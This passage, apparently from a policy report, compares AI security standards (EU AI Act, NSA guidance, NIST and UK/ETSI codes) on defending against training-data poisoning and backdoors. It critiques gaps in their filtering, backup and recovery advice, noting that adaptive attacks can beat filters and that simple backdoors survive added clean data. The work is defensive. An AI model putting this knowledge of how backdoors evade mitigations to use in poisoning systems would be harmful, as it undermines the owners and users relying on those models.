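| **EU AI Act**: binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Required | Required by implication | Required where appropriate | Absent | Absent |
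| **NSA joint sheet**: voluntary | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Absent |
| **Cybersecurity profile, Megas and colleagues**: preliminary draft | Recommended | Unclear | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended for backups |
| **NIST overlay for predictive AI**: outline | Recommended | Absent so far | Recommended | Absent so far; general backups assumed | Absent so far; general plan tests assumed |
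| **UK government code**: voluntary | Required | Unclear | Required | Recommended only as a "known good state" | Required |
| **ETSI EN 304 223**: voluntary | Required | Unclear | Required | Recommended only as a "known good state" | Required |

### Where the texts fall short of the evidence

The texts agree most about checking data for poison, the task for which owners have the least reliable methods. The NSA sheet describes filtering bad data out of the training sets for large general-purpose models as still an active area of research, especially at web scale. It therefore says that prescribing precise methods is impractical, and calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

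The sheet asks suppliers for evidence that their filters work, such as test results. Experiments by Koh and colleagues showed that good results against older attacks can mislead a buyer. A buyer should ask which attacks the supplier tested and whether anyone designed an attack to beat that filter.

Some of the advice works better against some kinds of poisoning than others. The NSA's suggestion of adding clean data would probably do little against a simple backdoor, as explained earlier. Megas and colleagues suggest adding to the data to "patch the vulnerability" after an incident, which has the same problem.

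The advice on backups also leaves out the details that determine whether a backup is useful. A company that overwrites its only backup every night could meet the advice to keep a protected, tested backup and still have no copy from before an attack. The NIST draft says that the stored data should be clean, but not how to establish that, how many versions to keep or how long to keep them.

Without waiting for better filters, a standard could require owners to keep dated copies for a stated period, put different people in charge of the copies and the working data, and time a trial rebuild. An auditor could check all of these measures without recognising any poisoned examples. The right period is harder to set because nobody has good data on how long poisoning usually goes unnoticed. A fixed number of years for every owner would be arbitrary, but a standard could require each owner to choose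 a period and justify it.

Model theft needs a different kind of recovery, because restoring a "known good state" brings back the same model the thief can study. None of the recovery provisions described above calls for owners to test a replacement against attacks designed on the stolen model.
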